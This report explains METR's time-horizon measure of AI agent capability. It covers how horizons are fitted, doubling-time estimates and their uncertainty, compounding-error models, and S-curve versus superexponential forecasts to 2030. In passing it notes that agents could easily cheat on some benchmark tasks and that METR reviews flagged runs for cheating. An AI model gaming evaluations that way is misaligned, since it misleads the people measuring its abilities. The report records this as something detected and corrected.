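# Extending AI agent capability trends to 2030: time horizons, the cost of autonomous software work, and whether exponential growth can continue

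## What is a time horizon, and what does extending its trend assume?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and runs in a loop, so it can work through a task in many steps without help. Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that the best agents can complete has grown roughly exponentially. Many forecasts of what AI will do by 2030 extend that curve. To judge them, readers need to know what the curve measures and what extending it assumes.

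The scaffold is the software around the model. It runs the commands that the model writes, returns the output, and repeats this until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. A token is the unit in which models read and write text, usually a word or part of one, and companies mostly charge for their models by the token. Training produces a model, and inference means running the finished model to do work. Compute is the amount of calculation used, either in training ("training compute") or in inference ("inference compute").

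### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ordinary test scores stop being informative once models approach full marks, and a score of 70% on one test isn't comparable to 70% on another. Measuring tasks in hours of human work puts a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025 on the same scale.

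Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A mid-length task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. A long one, speeding up a tool for testing financial trades, takes eight hours. A program scores every result, and for tasks that aren't simply pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark at about the level that humans reached.

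METR then timed people doing the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years of experience on average. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. One very slow person distorts this mean less than an ordinary average. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human time, so its researchers estimated one.

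The agent gets the same instructions and tools as the humans did, and about eight runs at each task. METR now has success rates on one side and human times on the other, and it fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shape, to success against the logarithm of human time. The formula amounts to this:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's record, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

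Take an invented agent that attempts six unrelated tasks eight times each:

| Human time | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 36% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 14% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 0.86, so the 50% horizon is two hours, although no task in the set takes two hours. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. METR (2026), a note on METR's modelling choices, gives the formula as h × (1/4)^(1/β), which here is 24 minutes. A gap of that size is normal, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

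The curve has only two parameters, so it can behave oddly, and horizon estimates are not reliable to the nearest hour. In the same note, METR changed every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

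### What the number does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for four hours. In a list of common misreadings, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

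A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably succeed at some two-hour tasks and reliably fail at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

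The human in the definition is someone new to the project. METR's tasks come with everything needed to do them, and the people it times haven't seen the project before, so the right comparison is a freelancer or a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and three AI models of the time failed it in every attempt. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to much less than a day's work by an experienced insider, at least where the work depends on knowing the project.

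The tasks also cover only software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR has applied the method to other fields and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

METR also rejects the common reading of the horizon as the task length below which people can hand work over to AI. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon, because that would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI does. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score,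 and agents do worse as tasks get messier.

### Extending the line

If the doubling time stays constant, the arithmetic is short:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that began by extending the trend. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November 2025. The end of 2026 is 13 months after that release. At the long-run doubling time of about seven months, the horizon would double 13/7, or 1.86, times, reaching 5 × 2^1.86, or about 18 hours. Cotra suspected that the trend had sped up and guessed 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for the next model, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, already thought the forecast was much too low.

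The doubling time matters far more in this formula than the starting point. Kwa and colleagues work through an example that starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and ends at one working month, which they count as 167 hours. That takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the true starting horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. The doubling time is also better measured than the starting point. In a blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant tried.

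A well-measured past pace is useful for forecasting only if it continues. Extending the trend therefore assumes that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it, that the curve will keep its shape, and that the measure will mean the same thing for longer tasks.

The formula's only input is time, but models have improved because of changes in how companies train them. Companies have used more compute (at least 10,000 times more for the leading models of 2025 than for GPT-2 in 2019, according to Kwa and colleagues), found methods that get the same capability from less compute (algorithmic progress), and more recently trained models specifically to act as agents. Kwa and colleagues doubt that compute can grow by many more factors of ten within five years, and expect this to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat. They also expect AI that helps with AI research to speed it up. Extending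 the trend unchanged to 2030 assumes that such changes roughly cancel out.

Growth is exponential when its doubling time is constant, and an exponential fits METR's data from 2019 to 2025 very well. So would the early part of an S-curve, which looks exponential before it levels off. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because there is no sign of levelling yet, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Growth could also be superexponential, with doubling times that get shorter. Kwa and colleagues give a logical reason to expect this eventually, because an AI that could do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity by any date. Their argument doesn't establish when doubling times would start to shorten.

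METR's model assumes that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates how difficulty rises with time from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model's time horizon could therefore grow a lot in that range with little gain in ability. If difficulty also rises unusually slowly or quickly among tasks that take weeks or months, the doubling time will change there even if the pace of AI progress does not.

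The human times are also weakest for long tasks. The enlarged suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Those tasks allow longer horizons to be measured, but it is also unclear what a very long horizon means. Work that takes a person months usually involves other people, and the tasks behind the original trend involved nobody else. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager,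 or could do that person's job with no feedback at all. METR could not tell from its tasks which is right, so a horizon of several work-years (2,000 hours each) has no settled meaning yet.

### Horizons, prices and computing power

The lowest price of running a model at a given level of capability and the growth of computing power also matter for 2030. A time horizon shows that an agent can do a piece of work at some success rate. The price of the run determines whether anyone would pay for it, and the supply of compute limits how many runs can happen at once.

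The trends also affect one another. More compute lets companies train stronger models, which have longer horizons, and lets each agent work longer on a task. Kwa and colleagues found that every model whose costs they tracked did better with a larger token budget, though most levelled off well before using it up. A measured horizon therefore depends partly on spending. Algorithmic progress lowers the price of a given capability and lets existing chips do more. Cheaper and more capable agents bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, but chips that serve customers are not available to train the next model. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore probably slow the trends in horizons and prices as well.

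## How fast have time horizons grown, and how well is the growth measured?

METR has published doubling times ranging from three to seven months. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different years and tasks. The last column shows how much time horizons would grow in a year at each doubling time.

| Published | Task suite | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
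| March 2025 | original, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | original | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | original | 2023 to late 2025 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | original | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 days | 10 times |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
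| November 2026 | enlarged again, with much longer tasks | pace at publication | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

### From seven months to under four

The seven-month figure comes from the March 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues, which covers six years of models, ending with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about an hour. METR ran newer models on the same tasks during 2025, and the long-run figure barely changed. But growth in recent years looked faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's suite at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point.

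In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, and it dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-measured 14 of its 33 models, since some of the others were no longer available and some were too weak to affect the trend. None of the 14 dates from before 2023, so METR's new long-run trend combines old measurements of the early models with new measurements of the later ones. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models from 2023 on, and from 109 days to 89 for models from 2024 on.

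Results on the original suite didn't show clearly whether growth had sped up. METR's 95% confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. On Time Horizon 1.1, the interval runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes it. The 89-day figure is much weaker evidence of a speedup, because METR gives no interval for it and only 11 of the 14 re-measured models led the field when they came out, some of them before 2024.

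Other measures also suggest a speed-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models cannot use external tools. However, it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Programs can check answers in programming and mathematics, which makes both fields well suited to the training methods of the past two years. The faster rate may therefore apply only to tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

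In 2026 METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough. By February even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), because the best models passed so much of it that METR could hardly use it to tell them apart. That month METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the suite, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, along with its warning about readings above 16 hours. It had no horizons at that stage for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

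Kinniment and colleagues' update of November 20, 2026, extended the range again with harder tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They did worse on separate tasks that call for judgement, so the 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time don't describe such work.

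Short accounts can easily confuse these figures. Newsroom America reported that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later result for models from 2023 on. The phrase "work week" also overstates a 27-hour horizon, which is about three and a half working days. A 40-hour week is almost 50% longer, although at the November pace the horizon would reach 40 hours in about two more months.

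The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, doesn't show that growth sped up during 2026. It is longer than the 89 days measured on Time Horizon 1.1 for models from 2024 on, and nearly the same as the 109 days measured on the original suite for the same period.

Drawing a line from one suite to the next doesn't work either, because the tasks are different. If the new tasks are harder for their length, they will give the same model a shorter horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1 when it came out in November 2025. Joining that to the 27 hours METR measured a year later gives a doubling time of five months in 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have led to 54 hours, twice what METR measured, but a factor of two is not a surprising gap between suites at this length.

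### Why a single reading is so uncertain

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve to each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite.

The interval is lopsided, with its lower end a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and its upper end a factor of 5.5 above it. To estimate a 50% horizon precisely, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Opus 4.6's results on the many shorter tasks ruled out a very low horizon, but very few tasks were much longer than 12 hours, so the data gave little evidence against a high one.

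Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. On the original suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks, it was 2.3 times the estimate, and the interval ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. This gain in precision was already lost with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

The estimates for those two models imply a doubling in about two months. Their intervals overlap a good deal, so the size of the step is poorly known, and one new point is not enough to show a change of pace. The overlap doesn't mean that the models may be equally capable, because both attempted the same tasks and a lucky selection would have raised both estimates. The trend is better established because it rests on many models. Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on Time Horizon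 1.1 grew about ninetyfold, so an error of a factor of two in one estimate matters much less.

Some of the uncertainty comes from METR's own procedures. When METR ran the original tasks on both of its software systems, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on Vivaria and 164 on Inspect. Of the five models METR compared, only GPT-4o and o3 did better on one system by more than chance would explain. With the new tasks the difference nearly vanished, and o3's horizon was 116 minutes on one system and 119 on the other. METR also has to decide which successes are genuine. AI models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score them. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published horizons. The mistake was in the regularisation, the part of the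 fitting procedure that restrains extreme estimates.

### How the choice of tasks changes the rate

An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Because estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened by about 20%.

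METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is natural when there is no strict rule for choosing them. They came from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, but had not passed its quality checks in time for the first paper. METR considers the new suite better overall. That seems right, but 131 days is the doubling time on these 228 tasks, not necessarily for software work in general.

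The 131-day doubling time falls within the original suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this is only mildly reassuring, because the interval is meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share most of their tasks. Replacing part of the suite changed the doubling time by a fifth, so an entirely new suite could change it more. Over four years, a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 gives more than two extra doublings, or a horizon about five times as long.

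### How long would the tasks take people?

For long tasks, most of the human completion times behind METR's chart are estimates, and the share of estimates rose when METR enlarged its task suite. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 long tasks in the original suite, but on only 5 of the 31 in the enlarged suite used for Time Horizon 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian report that across the whole suite, 29% of tasks have a time estimated by an expert instead of measured from successful attempts.

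METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could be too high or too low. METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would need, because its contractors are new to each project. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, which biases the estimates downward. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after ten. METR would record four hours, although a typical person would need longer. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

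METR's analysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, including for tasks that few people attempted or nobody completed. The intervals around the horizons grew by only 14%, so random errors in the timings largely cancel out. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times could still put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3.

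The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variants because scaling every task's length by the same factor scales every model's horizon equally. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would go from about five hours to ten and GPT-4's from three and a half minutes to seven, and there would still be six and a half doublings between them.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to its more skilled people, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, the newest models have longer horizons than METR reports, and growth has been faster. If the recorded times were right for short tasks but half of what they should be for the longest, the time horizon would have doubled seven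 and a half times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, and the doubling time would be 13% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Task selection therefore seems to be a bigger problem for measuring the growth rate than how people were timed, because it moved the doubling time by twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's variants.

### Is a doubling worth the same everywhere?

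A well-measured doubling time could still mislead if some doublings are much easier than others, as Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. METR uses the logarithm of human time as its measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, shared by all models, that can be flat in some places and steep in others but never falls. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve.

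To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the formulas to four and predicted the results in the fifth. Both versions predicted better than a METR-style straight line on all 12 scores. Apart from the flat stretch, the curve was close to straight.

They also found that repeated runs add less information than their number suggests. If the runs were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. Rerunning a task therefore does little to narrow the uncertainty, and METR can only narrow it by building more tasks.

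The flat stretch matters for the measured trend because the leading models of 2023 and 2024 had horizons within it. GPT-4's was about three and a half minutes and GPT-4o's about six. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases to values outside METR's 95% intervals. The fast growth since 2023 might be partly an artifact of models crossing a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

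There are two reasons to doubt this. First, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling the results were almost identical to METR-style horizons. A straight line fitted to a model's results on all tasks cuts across the flat stretch instead of following it, so METR's chart tracks ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Second, growth was just as fast above the flat stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached more than five hours nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method does not use release dates, so it does not favour any particular trend.

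### Beyond a working day

The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that if the curve has another flat or steep stretch beyond that, METR's usual straight-line fit will not show it.

How precisely a task is specified may matter even more. In early 2026, when METR's estimate for the best model was about 12 hours, AI agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected. Cotra concludes that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. Horizons for the same generation of models could thus differ by a factor of ten, depending on how precisely the task was specified.

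Long projects are also easier to divide than short tasks, and a team will often finish a month's work sooner than one person would. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A METR colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give quite different numbers for long projects.

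For a forecast to 2030, the approximate growth rate is the most reliable part of this record. On METR's tasks, horizons have doubled every three to five and a half months since 2023, with most of the evidence near four, compared with every six or seven months since 2019. The level of the horizons is less certain, but at the November pace an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by only a little over four months. The scale is least reliable above about a day, because METR has timed few people on tasks that long and a horizon of 100 hours could mean quite different things depending on the tasks.

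## Why would time horizons grow exponentially, and could the curve bend?

Scores on a fixed test rise, slow down and stop near 100%, and most other measures of AI performance do not grow exponentially either. Time horizons can grow exponentially for the same models, because small improvements in reliability matter far more on long tasks than on short ones.

### How errors add up over a long task

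Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get every step right, and each step fails with probability e, independently of the others. The chance of success is then (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 50% and solving for n gives the horizon, counted in steps:

50% horizon = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

The horizon is thus inversely proportional to the error rate. In the table below, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

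| Error rate per step | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 78% |
| 0.125% | 554 steps | 88% |

The horizon doubles each time, while success on the 100-step task rises by 24 points, then 17, then 10. Someone tracking only the 100-step task would conclude that progress was running out. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to explain the growth of time horizons. It credits the arithmetic to Sinha and colleagues, who showed that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can still produce exponential growth in task length.

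For the horizon to grow exponentially, the error rate has to keep halving at regular intervals. Fogelson and colleagues argue that it should, because error typically falls as a power of training compute, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the error rate by a fixed proportion. Compute has grown exponentially, so the error rate has shrunk exponentially and the horizon has grown exponentially.

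This explains the shape of the trend better than its speed. Using standard estimates of how language models improve with scale, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. The 10,000-fold increase in compute between GPT-2 and the leading models of 2025 is therefore enough for only about two halvings, which would make the horizon four times as long. But a horizon that doubles every seven months becomes more than a thousand times as long in six years. Algorithmic progress accounts for some of the difference. Training models specifically for agentic work may also reduce their errors on it much faster than general training does. If so, much of the growth came from a series of inventions, which are less dependable than a regular relationship between compute and error.

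The same arithmetic shows one way the curve could bend. Suppose one step in a thousand fails however good the model is, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous. The horizon could then never exceed about 690 steps. Growth would look exponential while avoidable errors far outnumbered unavoidable ones, then level off.

Better error recovery bends the curve upward. An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs 80% of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 1%. If it learns to repair 90%, the effective rate falls to 0.5% and the horizon doubles, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. As the share of repaired mistakes approaches 100%, the horizon grows without limit.

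### The half-life model

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the time a person would need. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−task length / half-life)

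An agent's half-life is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, all these horizons double every seven months, which matches the doubling times Kwa and colleagues found of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

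The levels match less well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, not three times. The model fits people worse still. Ord noted that the people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, success at 12 hours should be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the model's figure for six hours.)

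In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter, k, to the formula:

success rate = 2^(−(task length / half-life)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply.

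| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The bottom right figure matches what METR observed for people at 12 hours. It also means that a person is more likely than an agent with the same 50% horizon to finish a very long task, but also more likely to fail a short one.

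One explanation for the falling failure rate is that agents recover from mistakes, though not as well as people do. Another is that the suite mixes tasks the agent is good at with tasks it isn't. An agent that hasn't failed in the first few hours of a task is probably on one it is good at, so it is less likely to fail in the next hour even if it never corrects a mistake.

The repeated runs suggest that an agent's success rate largely reflects a mix of tasks it can do reliably and tasks it cannot do at all. GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. An agent that failed through random slips would have had mixed results much more often. Much of the growth in horizons may therefore come from models gaining abilities that let them reliably complete tasks they could not do before.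 The arithmetic of step errors does not explain why such gains would come at a steady exponential pace.

Hamilton's k has hardly changed as models have improved. Progress has lowered the failure rate by the same proportion at every stage of a task, which supports projecting that the 80% horizon will grow at the same pace as the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizon and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach the present 50% horizon in seven to nine months.

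The data barely constrain time horizons at very high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of 23 minutes under a constant failure rate, but about a minute and a half with k at 0.6. METR's formula fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as Hamilton's does. Ord prefers Hamilton's formula because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right.

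### Would an S-curve show up in the data?

An S-curve (also called a logistic or sigmoid curve) has a ceiling and a turning point, the date when it reaches half the ceiling and starts to flatten. Long before the turning point, it is almost exactly exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the turning point one doubling time later leaves this early part almost unchanged. A ceiling a thousand times higher, with a turning point ten doubling times later, therefore fits the early data equally well.

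METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve because of this instability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had briefly considered one and put the turning point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used METR's data on the 15 models that led the field between 2019 and November 2025, and put the turning point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

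The disagreement comes partly from how each team scored the fit. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so underestimating a two-hour horizon by 12 minutes counts nine times as much as estimating a four-minute horizon at eight minutes. The last few models therefore largely determine their curve, and the six years of earlier growth barely affect it. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested those models only on the data used to fit them.

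The simple S-curve also failed almost at once. Its supposed turning point fell between the releases of o3 in April 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. Those models had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, according to METR figures listed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the turning point, so the ceiling must be roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the same tasks. METR had published that result seven weeks before the date on the paper.

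Ge and colleagues rely more on another model, which has a reason behind it. They treat capability as the product of two technologies, each following its own S-curve:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from larger models and more data, and reasoning ability comes from training models to work through problems at length. Fitting both to METR's results puts the turning point for base ability at November 21, 2024, two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the turning point for reasoning ability at June 6, 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then flattens.

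Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points grows roughly exponentially until the last turning point and then stops. On this view, exponential growth lasts as long as new techniques keep taking over from those that run out. That seems a fair description of how AI has progressed. Extending METR's trend would then assume that someone will find the next technique in time, which can't be determined by fitting a curve to past horizons. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field, and consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

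In the simplified version they prove, however, growth slows a little each time a technique runs out. Measured growth has sped up, with doubling times since 2023 shorter than the long-run average. The fitted version allows for a speed-up because reasoning arrives late and multiplies everything else, but the flattening it predicts for the summer of 2026 has not appeared. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

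That pace is strong evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though the November update came less than five months after the predicted departure from METR's trend. It is much weaker evidence against a plateau in 2028, because an S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later turning point would fit all the measurements so far.

### Could growth be faster than exponential?

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, relied partly on the curve bending upward. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company, much faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. In some of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

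If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings take only 45 months in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite at that point. The table starts from the forecast's central values for March 2025, which are an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

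| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 18 months | 15 months |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| unlimited | infinitely many | never | 45 months |

Lifland gave faster-than-exponential growth a 45% chance and exponential growth 45%. Jurkovic gave faster-than-exponential growth a 40% chance. Both gave a 10% chance to growth that slows.

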